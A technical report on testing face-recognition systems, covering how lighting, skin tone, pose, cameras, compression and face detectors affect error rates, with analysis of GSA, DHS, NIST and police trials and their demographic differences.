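The study of bank customers used to test synthetic rankings could also test group differences, if customers agreed to give their age, sex, birthplace and ethnicity. The bank would use one fixed threshold per algorithm and compare each selfie with the documents of other people in the same group. A group of 1,000 people gives 999,000 impostor comparisons, which would produce about 300 false matches at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.03% and 30 at 0.003%, enough to detect a tenfold difference. At an FMR of 0.0003%, a group that size would produce only three false matches, so the bank would need about 3,000 people from the group to get 27.

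The bank needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false non-match rates of 1% and 2%. Each person should take one selfie at home and another at a branch with good light and a good camera. If a difference between groups largely disappears at the branch, it is caused by the way people take pictures at home, and tests on good portraits could not have predicted it.

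The researchers would then measure the same groups in an archive and in a synthetic dataset, with the same algorithms and thresholds, and check whether the ratios between groups match those among customers, say to within a factor of two. At least one algorithm should have an unusual pattern, such as a low FMR on East Asian faces, because a synthetic dataset with too many East Asian lookalikes would seem accurate for most algorithms. The error would show up only with an algorithm that handles real East Asian faces well.

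## How lighting, pose, cameras and networks change the results

Light, head pose, the camera and the network connection affect a picture before the software compares it with another. They can remove facial detail or stop the system from finding a face at all. The best recent algorithms tolerate poor images far better than older ones did, so a result from 2018 may exaggerate the problem for a system bought today. But an installed system can contain old components alongside a new algorithm.

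### Light and skin tone

A camera normally uses one exposure for the whole picture. If a person stands in front of a bright window, the camera lets in less light and the face comes out dark. Darker skin reflects less light, so at the same exposure a darker-skinned face comes out darker still. An invented example shows the effect on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, ignoring the adjustments that real cameras make afterwards.

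| Exposure | Brightness range of a lighter face | Brightness range of a darker face |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120–180 | 30–45 |
| A quarter of normal | 30–45 | 8–11 |
| Twice normal | 240–255, with most of the face at the maximum | 60–90 |

Software can only use differences that the picture records. At a quarter of the normal exposure, the whole darker face spans only about four brightness steps, and sensor noise may be larger than that. Doubling the exposure helps the darker face but removes most of the detail from the lighter one. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2023) measured this loss of information in underexposed and overexposed faces in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*. They recommend adjusting the light for each person wherever an operator controls it.

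Early evidence that the camera matters came from a US Department of Homeland Security trial in 2018, in which 363 volunteers used eleven commercial capture systems (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019, *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*). People with darker skin had longer transactions and lower match scores against their own reference pictures. The difference in scores was large for some capture systems and almost negligible for the most accurate one. Since the same algorithm matched all the pictures, the capture systems must have caused that variation.

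Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. For each one, they built a model to predict people's scores and kept only the personal characteristics that improved the prediction. The lightness of the face stayed in 61% of the models and race in only 6%, always together with lightness. These studies measured scores, though, and a person with a lower score is still accepted as long as it stays above the threshold.

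*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a later Homeland Security trial of two kiosks that were about to go into wide use. Of 624 volunteers, kiosk A failed to get a usable picture of two, and kiosk B failed with 44. Kiosk B found faces with an old method from OpenCV, a free software library. To check whether this method caused the failures, the researchers ran three free face detectors on kiosk A's pictures and on carefully taken portraits of the same people. The table shows how often each detector failed to find the face.

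| Detector | Portraits | Kiosk A's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's older method | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0% | 4.02% |
| A newer neural network | 0% | 0% |

For volunteers without glasses or head coverings, the older OpenCV method had an estimated failure rate on the kiosk pictures of 0.28% for those with the lightest skin and 24.34% for those with the darkest. The second figure has a standard error of eight percentage points, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Even so, a tester with only the portraits would have seen two failures in total and no difference between groups.

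Besides the lighting, the portraits differed from the kiosk pictures because the volunteers had taken off their glasses and head coverings and stood in front of a plain grey background. *Face Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (Busch, 2026) describes a new dataset that could isolate the effect of exposure. It contains pictures of each person from two cameras at five exposures, from a quarter of normal to four times normal, along with instrument measurements of their skin colour. If error rates no longer differ between skin tones when each person's picture is correctly exposed, the remedy is better lighting rather than a different algorithm.

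### Turned and tilted heads

When a head turns, the features on the front of the face appear narrower in the picture, roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle. They appear at 71% of their full width at 45° and at half at 60°. The nose and cheek also start to hide the far eye. As the angle grows, the software has to produce similar templates from pictures that have less of the face in common. It can learn to do this only if its training photographs include enough turned heads.

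Recent algorithms differ widely in how well they handle head turns. In NIST's results for visa and border photographs, a turn of 45° or more raises the median rejection rate about fivefold. The best algorithm still rejects only about one genuine pair in 400, so a buyer of that software could almost ignore head turns of this kind.

Tilt can also make results differ between people for reasons unrelated to their faces. A fixed camera photographs a tall person from below. Sirotin and Vemury found lower scores for taller people and thought camera height was the likely reason. In the 2025 kiosk trial, height was the strongest influence on the Dlib detector. Its estimated failure rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest volunteers to 22.8% for the tallest, again with a large standard error. A camera that moves up and down or a better detector would probably remove most of this difference.

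### Phone cameras

People hold a phone much closer to their face than a passport photographer stands, which changes the face's proportions in the picture. If the ears are 12 cm further from the camera than the tip of the nose, a camera 30 cm from the nose enlarges it by a factor of 42/30, or 1.40, relative to the ears. At 1.5 metres the factor is only 162/150, or 1.08. The nose therefore looks about 30% larger relative to the ears in the selfie than in the passport picture. This happens even with a perfect lens, and a wide-angle lens also stretches faces near the edge of the picture.

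Phones then process the image. They may merge several exposures, brighten the face, smooth out noise and sharpen edges. Brightening can make a badly lit face easier to recognize, while smoothing can remove detail the algorithm would have used. An update to the phone's software may change any of these steps, so a test on last year's phones can go out of date even if the face-recognition software stays the same.

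There are few published measurements of how much perspective or automatic processing affects matching. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes Homeland Security's smartphone trials, but these compared whole products, so they do not isolate the effect of the lens or the processing. To do that, a tester would have to photograph the same people at two distances with the processing on and off.

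Tests of fixed cameras give a better idea of how much the equipment matters in general. A Homeland Security official attributed 75% of the errors in the department's 2022 trial to problems capturing the image, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool*. The Bipartisan Policy Center gave a figure of 97% for a trial in the same year, but by either count, capture problems caused most of the errors.

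### Compression and slow connections

Apps often compress pictures before sending them, discarding detail that people hardly notice. Moderate compression seems to do little harm. In *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* (2022), JPEG compression at a quality setting of 95 made no noticeable difference to the false match rate (FMR), while a setting of 5 raised it most. With models trained on uncompressed pictures, the increase was greatest for people with darker skin. JPEG usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and keeping colour at full resolution lowered the FMR for every group.

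The most detailed recent measurements concern much smaller files, meant for a QR code on an identity document. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, tested ten existing compression methods and one they had developed for their employer, the face-recognition supplier Innovatrics. Accuracy can collapse suddenly as files shrink. On good portraits, JPEG gave an equal error rate of 0.25% at 1,024 bytes and 33.4% at 512 bytes. At 512 bytes and an FMR of 0.01%, the share of genuine pairs rejected was between 28% and 98% for JPEG and three newer formats, 6.0% for WebP, and 1.8% for the better version of Innovatrics' method. On more varied pictures, the rates for WebP and this version of Innovatrics' method rose to 24.3% and 6.9%.

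The effect on different skin tones also depended on the compression method. At 1,024 bytes, the older format JPEG 2000 widened the gap in equal error rate between skin-tone groups by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, to between 11 and 20 times its original size. The other methods widened it by at most 1.7 points. On the varied pictures, errors did not rise steadily from lighter to darker skin, so Hurtik and Sochor do not conclude that compression hurts darker-skinned people most. The equal error rate combines false matches and false non-matches, so the result is hard to compare with the 2022 finding on false matches.

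File format and size alone don't predict how much compression will harm recognition. With JPEG 2000 at 1,024 bytes and an FMR of 0.01%, about 38% of genuine pairs were rejected in Hurtik and Sochor's test. In results that Busch presented for the same format, size and FMR, 10 of about 40,000 pairs were rejected, compared with four for uncompressed pictures. His group had first shrunk the pictures to a width of 56 pixels and blurred everything around the face, which left more bytes for the face. The photographs and algorithms also differed, so the preparation may explain only part of the gap.

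An internal Innovatrics test gives some idea of how much compression increases errors on harder pictures. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, compressing images for QR codes raised the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 0.28% to at most 1.2% on visa photographs and from 1.66% to at most 3.61% on identity cards, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*.

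A slow connection can cause failures unrelated to face matching. A 3-megabyte picture takes 48 seconds to send at 0.5 megabits per second. If the app times out after 30 seconds, the user fails even though the picture was good. Compressing the picture to 300 kilobytes cuts the time to about five seconds and probably barely reduces accuracy. Stronger compression can therefore allow more users to pass on a slow connection.

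Dropped video frames mainly affect liveness checks, which may need to detect a movement. Suppose each frame has an independent 95% chance of arriving. A check that needs ten frames in a row, with no retries, would succeed about 60% of the time. If it could use any ten out of 15 frames, it would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts. Real connections tend to lose several frames at once, so the second design would be less reliable in practice. Public tests rarely report timeouts or lost frames, and an archive of pictures cannot contain them.

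### The forensic line-up experiment

Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, used synthetic faces to study pictures like those from security cameras. They used commercial software that combines rendering and generation to produce 200,000 images of 8,000 invented people. In each trial, a recogniser compared a picture of a "suspect" with six police-style portraits. One showed the suspect, and the other five showed the people that recogniser scored as most similar to the suspect. A trial counted as correct if the true match scored highest, so guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

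The team tested two well-known networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. Other researchers had reported accuracies of 95% to 99% for them. The table shows the line-up test results. All rows except the first are for synthetic faces.

| Pictures of the suspect | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Real web photographs | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Synthetic faces, no added difficulty | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Dark glasses or mask | 68.2% | 91.4% |
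| Head turned or tilted by more than 30° | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| Low light | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| All three | 63.1% | 88.4% |

According to the paper's summary, accuracy fell from more than 95% to as low as 65%, and the lowest figure in the detailed results is 63.1%. Most of that fall came from the similarity of the faces in the line-up rather than from poor images. FaceNet's accuracy on synthetic faces rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when the team chose less similar people for the other five portraits. Glasses, pose and darkness together lowered FaceNet's accuracy by another 12 percentage points and ArcFace's by seven. Lookalikes are therefore a serious problem for investigators, but the experiment does not show that poor images alone reduce accuracy from 95% to 65%.

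Testing on synthetic faces also understated ArcFace's failure rate, which was 4.4% on the synthetic line-ups and 17.3% on the real ones. Norman and colleagues suggest that ArcFace works best on clean images because its developers removed noisy ones from its training set.

They then tried to correct for such differences. For blur, low resolution and other kinds of image damage, they measured accuracy at each level on both real and synthetic faces. If *R(x)* is the accuracy on real faces at damage level *x*, and *S(x)* the accuracy on synthetic ones, they looked for an adjusted level *g(x)* such that

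S(g(x)) = R(x).

For example, if real faces gave 60% accuracy at blur level 3 and synthetic faces gave the same accuracy at level 5, level 5 on synthetic faces would be matched to level 3 on real ones. The two curves agreed well after this adjustment, but the adjustment forces them to agree. A proper test would find *g* with one algorithm and use it to predict the results of another algorithm, or of two kinds of damage combined.

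The team had no such correction for glasses, pose or low light. The low-light result is especially hard to apply to real rooms because a real camera in the dark also tends to produce noise and motion blur, which the experiment tested separately. Synthetic scenes can show, at little expense, which changes a given algorithm is sensitive to, but measuring how many real suspects it would miss still requires photographing real people in the same conditions.

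### Conditions that are harmless alone

Testers like to vary one condition at a time because it requires fewer tests and shows what caused a change. With six conditions at three levels each, this method takes 13 tests, while testing every combination takes 729. But it can miss large failures. For example, in a hypothetical system, genuine scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold is 0.50. Dim light lowers every score by 0.10, and so does a turned head.

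| Condition | Average genuine score | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Good light, facing the camera | 0.80 | 0.01% |
| Dim light | 0.70 | 0.6% |
| Turned head | 0.70 | 0.6% |
| Dim light and turned head | 0.60 | 10.6% |

When dim light and a turned head occur together, the share of genuine users who fail is nine times the roughly 1.2% a tester might expect from looking at each condition separately. Each seems nearly harmless on its own. Their effects on the score simply add up, but the second loss pushes a much thicker part of the bell curve below the threshold, so the FNMR rises steeply. It would rise further if dim light also made a turned head harder to process.

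JPEG XL and HEIF both work well at 1,024 bytes, but when Hurtik and Sochor compressed pictures with JPEG XL and then HEIF, the equal error rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. JPEG XL followed by AVIF added 7 to 13 points, while the remaining pairs of modern formats added less than about one point. A bank could run into this problem if its app uses one format and its archive uses another, even if both suppliers had tested their own part and found nothing wrong.

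In the kiosk trial, too, the failures depended on both the detector and the pictures. The old OpenCV detector had a failure rate of 8% on kiosk A's pictures but did well on portraits, and the newer detector had no failures on kiosk A's pictures.

The line-up experiment gives weaker evidence that difficulties do extra harm when combined. If ArcFace's three separate changes in accuracy added up, its accuracy with all three difficulties would be 89.9%, and the measured figure was 88.4%. For FaceNet, the same calculation gives 62.8%, almost exactly the measured 63.1%. Norman and colleagues compared FaceNet's results with 73.1%, its accuracy on real photographs. Starting from that figure, the calculation gives 67.6%, which wrongly suggests that combining the difficulties did extra harm.

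### How much bad pictures matter to recent algorithms

Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, has shown that the best software can now match very different photos of the same person. In June 2026, he described enrolling his 2004 portrait among 12 million other people and searching for himself with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, when given a picture of him in shadow, one with his head tilted by 55° and one in full profile. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

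These are demonstrations with one or two faces, and Grother's figures show that people between 30 and 60 are the easiest to recognise. Still, the results are consistent with NIST's large-scale results for turned heads. Grother describes a "capture envelope", a range of conditions in which developers expect recognition to work. One version on his slides limits turning and nodding of the head to 5° and leaning to 8°, so the best algorithms now work far outside it.

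This tolerance makes it harder to judge a picture by its quality. The best-known free tool for measuring picture quality is OFIQ, which Germany's information security office developed and eu-LISA maintains. It scores each picture from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). The accompanying ISO/IEC standard sets no minimum score because the right minimum depends on the use, according to eu-LISA's *OFIQ FAQ*.

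Researchers for Homeland Security tested OFIQ, which scores the quality of face pictures, with 16 commercial face-recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reported that the overall score had "extremely limited utility" for the department's purposes. The systems accurately matched many pictures that OFIQ had rated as very poor, and filtering out low-rated pictures did not reduce errors by much. Taking another picture sometimes brought no significant improvement, though the researchers thought the score could help in choosing the best of several pictures. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, September 2026) reported that tests by NIST and the UN refugee agency also showed that poor scores do not always predict matching failures.

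Busch views OFIQ more favourably. He points out that it did best in a NIST comparison of quality tools, which measured how far the FNMR falls when a system discards the worst-rated pictures. He also values OFIQ's separate ratings for things like pose and closed eyes, because users can see from them what to correct.

Both sides can be right. Suppose a good algorithm wrongly rejects 20 of 10,000 genuine pairs, and a quality tool discards the worst 500 pictures, which account for ten of those errors. The tool removes ten times as many errors as random discarding would, and the FNMR among the remaining pairs falls from 0.2% to about 0.1%. But the other 490 discarded pictures would have matched, so even the best available tool can turn away 49 good users for every error it prevents.

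A quality score also rates only one of the two pictures being compared. A sharp new portrait gets a high score even if the reference photograph shows the same person as a child.

### What still defeats good systems

Grother lists very poor pictures, long gaps in time, children and injuries as the main remaining causes of error. Even in his search for himself, none of the ten algorithms returned him among the first 50 candidates from one picture, and only one found him from another, in 15th place. In a separate test with border photographs, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose reference picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Some other algorithms did much better.

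Even the leading algorithm still rejects about one in 30 pairs of photographs of the same person in tests on NIST's images from unattended kiosks, which include tilted and partly cropped faces.

Most of the other serious failures happen before matching. The old face detector in kiosk B comes from a library downloaded more than half a million times a day, according to Cook and colleagues, so other products probably use it too. A buyer who asks only which matching algorithm a product contains would not learn which detector it uses. Replacing the detector is easy, because the same library can run the newer one, which failed on none of the kiosk pictures.

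Very small faces can cause the software to match two different people. Grother gives the example of a face in a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels, and advises against giving such pictures to the algorithm at all. A minimum size would therefore be worth having even if it didn't reduce the number of genuine users the system rejects.

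## What happens when people use the whole system

In a US government study of five commercial identity checks, the best product rejected about one in ten legitimate users, and the worst rejected more than half. Participants took the pictures themselves, outside a laboratory and with their own phones, so the rejections resulted from unreadable documents and failed liveness checks as well as from faces the software did not match.

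The General Services Administration (GSA) ran the study because it operates Login.gov, which has more than 100 million users, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). It wanted to know whether online identity checks would shut out some groups more than others.

### The General Services Administration study

From August 2023 to April 2024, GSA recruited people across the United States and its territories through community groups, social media and survey panels. Fatima and colleagues analysed the results of the 3,991 who completed every test. Participants reported their own age, gender and ethnicity, and chose their skin tone from the ten shades of the Monk scale.

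Each person used all five products in random order, photographing an identity card and taking a selfie for each. GSA hid the brand names as far as it could and did not tell people whether they had passed. The table lists each product's end-to-end false rejection rate, using the paper's animal names for the products.

| Product | False rejection rate | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
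|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black people; people with the darkest skin tones (both rejected more often) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

The margin is not the uncertainty in the overall rate, which is only about one percentage point with nearly 4,000 people. It is the distance from the overall rate at which Fatima and colleagues call a group's result inequitable. They compared 13 groups: five ethnic groups, women and men, three age bands and three bands of skin tone. With that many comparisons, some group will probably look unusual by chance, so they used a bootstrap to find out how large a chance difference could be:

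1. Calculate the rejection rate *p* for everyone and the rate *p_g* for each group *g*.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the participants, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Each person keeps their group labels and test results.
3. Calculate each group's rate again in the new sample, *p\*_g*.
4. Record the largest change in any group, φ = max |*p\*_g* − *p_g*|.
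5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 values of φ.
6. Take the 97.5th percentile of those values as the margin *M*. A group whose rate lies outside *p* ± *M* counts as inequitably treated.

Step 4 keeps only the largest change, so one margin covers all 13 groups, and the smallest groups largely determine it. The band with the darkest skin had only 576 participants. At Marmot's rejection rate, the standard error for a group that size is 1.3 percentage points, so the 4.5-point margin is about 3.5 standard errors. For a group of 2,000 people, the same margin is more than six standard errors. A large group could therefore differ from the average by three points, far more than chance would explain, and the product would still pass as equitable.

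"Equitable" in this study means only that no group differed from the overall rate by more than about 4 to 8 points. Marmot could have rejected 6.5% of one group and 14.5% of another and still counted as equitable. As in the British police tests, a smaller sample would have made more products look equitable. Badger and Wombat have almost equal rejection rates, but Badger's margin is much wider, probably because Fatima and colleagues had to remove more participants from its results. Even Hedgehog, which rejected most of the people who tried it, had no group outside its margin.

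The evidence on skin tone is stronger than the table suggests. Only Dingo exceeded its margin for the darkest skin tones, but Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog came close to theirs. Four of the five products therefore had results in the same direction, though these results are not independent because the same people tested every product. Dingo's two results may also reflect a single effect, since many of the same people were probably in both groups.

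### Who and what the study left out

Some participants gave up partway, for technical or personal reasons, and Fatima and colleagues excluded them. The researchers suspect that people who stayed to the end were more comfortable with the technology, which would make the published rates too low. If, for example, 500 people dropped out and Marmot would have rejected half of them, its false rejection rate among everyone who started would be 14.9% instead of 10.5%.

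The study's failure rates could also be too high because participants did not know they had failed, whereas a bank's customer usually finds out and can try again in better light.

The study also doesn't report how many impostors were accepted, although GSA mixed some known fraudulent attempts into the test so that suppliers could not simply tune their products to accept everyone. Without false acceptance rates, an agency can't tell from these figures whether Marmot has the best technology or is just the most lenient.

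Fatima and colleagues argue that a 10% error rate has to be compared with the alternatives, since visiting an office is less convenient and a check based on name, birth date and social security number is easier to cheat. This is a reasonable argument for offering online checks, but a weak one for making them the only way to claim a benefit.

The published analysis does not show which step rejected people. In its blog post *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA said that researchers would examine this and the effect of the phone model for a report due in 2025.

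### Homeland Security's tests of each step

The Department of Homeland Security instead tested the steps separately at its Maryland Test Facility. Its first test series, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, began in 2023. The table gives the losses among legitimate users reported in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* and in the site's earlier account of the selfie test.

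| Step | Systems | Legitimate users or documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the document is real | 12 | Unpublished; the department advises choosing systems below 10% |
| Extracting the face from the document | 16 | Below 1% for six systems; above 50% for three |
| Matching that face with a selfie | 12 | Median of about 0.2%; above 90% for two systems |
| Active liveness check, usually a video | 6 | 6% to 59%, with a median of 15% |
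| Passive liveness check | 15 | Up to 38%, with a median of zero |

A typical system rejected very few genuine users at the matching step. In the selfie test, 55% of the errors occurred when software tried to extract the portrait from the document, often because the card was rotated in the picture. Active liveness checks rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, the rejection rate was significantly higher for older people in ten of the 12 combinations of system and phone. Matching tests on archived images cannot detect that kind of age difference.

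Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometric centre, told Nextgov/FCW that of the more than 3,000 ways a buyer could combine the steps, only 5% let at least 90% of legitimate users through (*DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy*, 2025). His team presumably calculated this from the results for each step, because it had tested the steps on different people.

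If failures at each step are independent, the share of users who pass is

(1 − d)(1 − m)(1 − l),

where *d*, *m* and *l* are the shares rejected by the document check, the face match and the liveness check. To let 90% through, three equally good steps must each pass about 96.5%. With a document check that rejects 10%, a match that rejects 1% and an active liveness check at the median of 15%, only 76% of users pass. Replacing the liveness check with a passive one that makes no errors raises this to 89%. A perfect matcher would have raised it by less than one point.

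Real failures are probably not independent. A scratched camera, for example, may cause someone to fail both the document check and the liveness check. The system in this example would turn away 24% of users if failures were independent, 15% if they overlapped as much as possible, and 26% if they never overlapped.

### The rally of 2025 and 2026

Homeland Security followed the demonstration with a Remote Identity Validation Rally. In the selfie test, 16 systems compared identity documents with selfies that 1,632 volunteers took on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten systems met the department's minimum requirements and five met its stricter goals for false matches, false non-matches and face extraction.

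Three systems had FNMRs above 50%. Yevgeniy Sirotin, who presented the results, thought some of the systems that performed poorly on every phone might have been badly configured or had trouble processing the images. A matcher that rejects half of all genuine users is more likely to have a software fault than a general weakness with faces, and the buyer would discover the fault in a short trial.

For the median system, impostors who resembled the account holder in age, sex and ethnicity succeeded 11 times as often as random ones. Only seven systems kept false matches from similar impostors to an acceptable level. One supplier, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by similar impostors, or 0.02%, although its rate for random impostors was below 0.01%. Only Paravision stayed below 0.01% for both groups. It had 26 false matches in nearly eight million impostor comparisons overall,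 according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

The earlier demonstration also showed that a threshold can miss its target false match rate (FMR) even when a commercial supplier sets it for an announced test. The department wanted an FMR of 1 in 10,000. With random impostors, four of the 14 systems had at least three times that rate, and five had a third of it or less. With similar impostors, ten systems were too lenient.

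The rally probably reused most of the pictures from the earlier demonstration, because that demonstration used the same three phone models and 1,633 volunteers. If so, the selfie test was a technology evaluation on stored images, although Mobile ID World describes the rally as more realistic than laboratory tests because it used ordinary phones. Neither trial shows how well the systems would work with a cheap phone or a cracked lens, which some of GSA's participants may have had.

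Document checks did worse than matching in the rally too. Of the seven systems tested, one met the goal for stopping forgeries and another met the goal for accepting genuine documents, but none met both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

### Why NIST's scores cannot be subtracted

Subtracting a matcher's FNMR in NIST's test from a product's end-to-end false rejection rate does not establish how many people were rejected because of other steps. Login.gov requires a matcher that rejects no more than 1 in 100 genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing*. Subtracting that rate would attribute about nine in ten of Marmot's rejections to other steps, a share that the Maryland results make plausible.

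Three of the five products in GSA's study use algorithms that NIST has tested, but the paper does not identify them. The suppliers' thresholds are also unpublished, whereas NIST sets each threshold to give a chosen false match rate. NIST's four main sets of photographs do not include selfies paired with pictures of identity cards.

Even a tester who knew the algorithm, the threshold and the pictures could not subtract the matcher's rejection rate from the whole product's to find the share of people turned away by the other steps, because the steps affect one another. Suppose that 1,000 people use a product whose matcher would reject 15 of them if it received every picture. A quality check first refuses 50 pictures, including ten of those 15. The matcher then rejects the other five, so the product turns away 55 people, or 5.5%. Subtracting the matcher's 1.5% leaves 4.0% for the quality check,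 which actually turned away 5.0%. For the same reason, a perfect matcher would let only five more people through, rather than 15.

### The same matcher on portraits and in the street

The comparison is cleaner for police cameras, because Mansfield tested one algorithm on the same volunteers in still pictures and in street video. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that the algorithm, made by the Japanese company NEC, was good. They wanted to know how it performed in operation, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

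On still pictures, the software ranked the right person first in all of about 4,000 searches. Only 13 of the correct matches scored below 0.653, mostly because of glasses or shadows over the eyes. With a threshold of 0.64, the software would therefore have missed at most 0.3% of the correct matches on still pictures, but it missed 21% in the street at the same threshold.

Most of those lost matches had scored only slightly too low. When Mansfield lowered the threshold from 0.64 to 0.56, the share of volunteers found rose from 79% to 94%. The remaining 6% scored lower still, or the software never detected their faces. Whether the near misses count as matching failures depends partly on the definition. The matcher gave the low scores, but it had given the same people high scores when they stood still for a photograph. Lowering the threshold also raised false alerts against a watchlist of 178,000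 from none to 1.15% of walks.

Other losses clearly happened before matching:

- The software discards faces that look unreliable or turn too far from the camera. At a threshold of 0.60, relaxing those settings raised the share of people found from 85% to 89%, and false alerts from ten to 12.
- The system found 91% of volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day it found 91% of those taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter people.
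- In Cardiff, extreme heat broke the cameras. Officers quickly installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and the system found far fewer people until Mansfield changed the detection settings for the smaller faces in its video.

Mansfield's headline figure of 89% is for a threshold of 0.60. The deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) all use 0.64. At that threshold, with the stricter detection settings, the test result was 79%. The force may have newer software by now, but the 89% figure was measured at a different threshold from the one its cameras now use.

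### False alerts per face and per alert

Police forces usually publish false alerts rather than missed people, and the false-alert rate depends on whether they divide by faces scanned or by alerts. Western Australia's police tried NEC's cameras from June to October 2026, in 100 deployments at 43 locations. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The force divides by faces scanned and reports an error rate of 0.00065%, while dividing by alerts gives 3.1%.

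The table compares this trial with three others. The January figures are totals for the 21 London deployments the Metropolitan Police recorded that month. The Oxford Circus figures come from Big Brother Watch (2023), a group that campaigns against the cameras, and the British Transport Police figures come from its *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

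| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, one day in 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| London, January 2026 | 306,651 | 200 | 2 | 0.00065% | 1.0% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London railway stations, 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The railway stations had the lowest error rate per face but the highest per alert, because their cameras raised only one false alert and found nobody the police wanted. London in January and Western Australia had the same error rate per face, but the share of alerts that were wrong was three times as high in Western Australia because London's cameras found a wanted person about three times as often. London's watchlist held about 17,000 people and Western Australia's around 4,000, according to Biometric Update's *Western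 Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

The number of false alerts per face scanned is the right figure for an innocent passer-by who wants to know the chance of a false alert, although Big Brother Watch objects that it makes the technology look far more accurate than it is. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the share of alerts that are wrong, which can change within a single trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face, one or two of those would have been false, or about 10% of the alerts.

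Dividing false alerts by comparisons gives a third rate, the closest to an FMR. In Western Australia, the system compared each face with a watchlist of around 4,000, for a total of about 5.5 billion comparisons. It produced fewer than two false alerts per billion, far below NIST's usual limit of one in a million. But the threshold was deliberately high, and the same people may have walked past many times, so the comparisons are not independent.

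Any of these rates can look perfect in a small trial. A British immigration trial at the port of Holyhead scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The true rate could still be 0.04% of faces, which would meet the trial's target of 0.1% but is about 60 times London's rate in January.

These calculations leave out the wanted people the cameras missed. If the software worked as well in Western Australia as in Mansfield's test, it found between 79% and 89% of the wanted people who walked past. Its 283 correct alerts would then mean between 35 and 75 misses. The force deletes the data on everyone who does not trigger an alert, which protects the privacy of passers-by but also means it cannot replay the video to check for misses.

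The police also lack a count of the faces scanned from each demographic group, which is needed to compare the groups' false-alert rates. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts among more than three million faces, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Eight of the ten people were Black, BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. Eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance about 5% of the time if half the passers-by were Black, but about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were.

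## Designing an evaluation that represents its users and conditions

A hypothetical government agency in an EU country handles 200,000 applications for housing support a year. It wants applicants to prove their identity from home by photographing an identity card and taking a selfie. Suppliers have sent it their NIST results, and one has also sent results from its own trial. The agency still does not know how many applicants would fail the check, or who they would be.

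### The claim, the users and the conditions

The agency should start by writing down what the system has to achieve, in figures that a test could prove wrong:

- At most 10% of legitimate applicants fail after three attempts, whichever step stops them.
- No group defined by age, sex or skin tone has a failure rate five percentage points or more above another's.
- At most one impostor in 10,000 passes the face match, even if the impostor has the same sex and a similar age and skin tone to the real applicant.
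- Anyone who fails can finish the application another way within a week.

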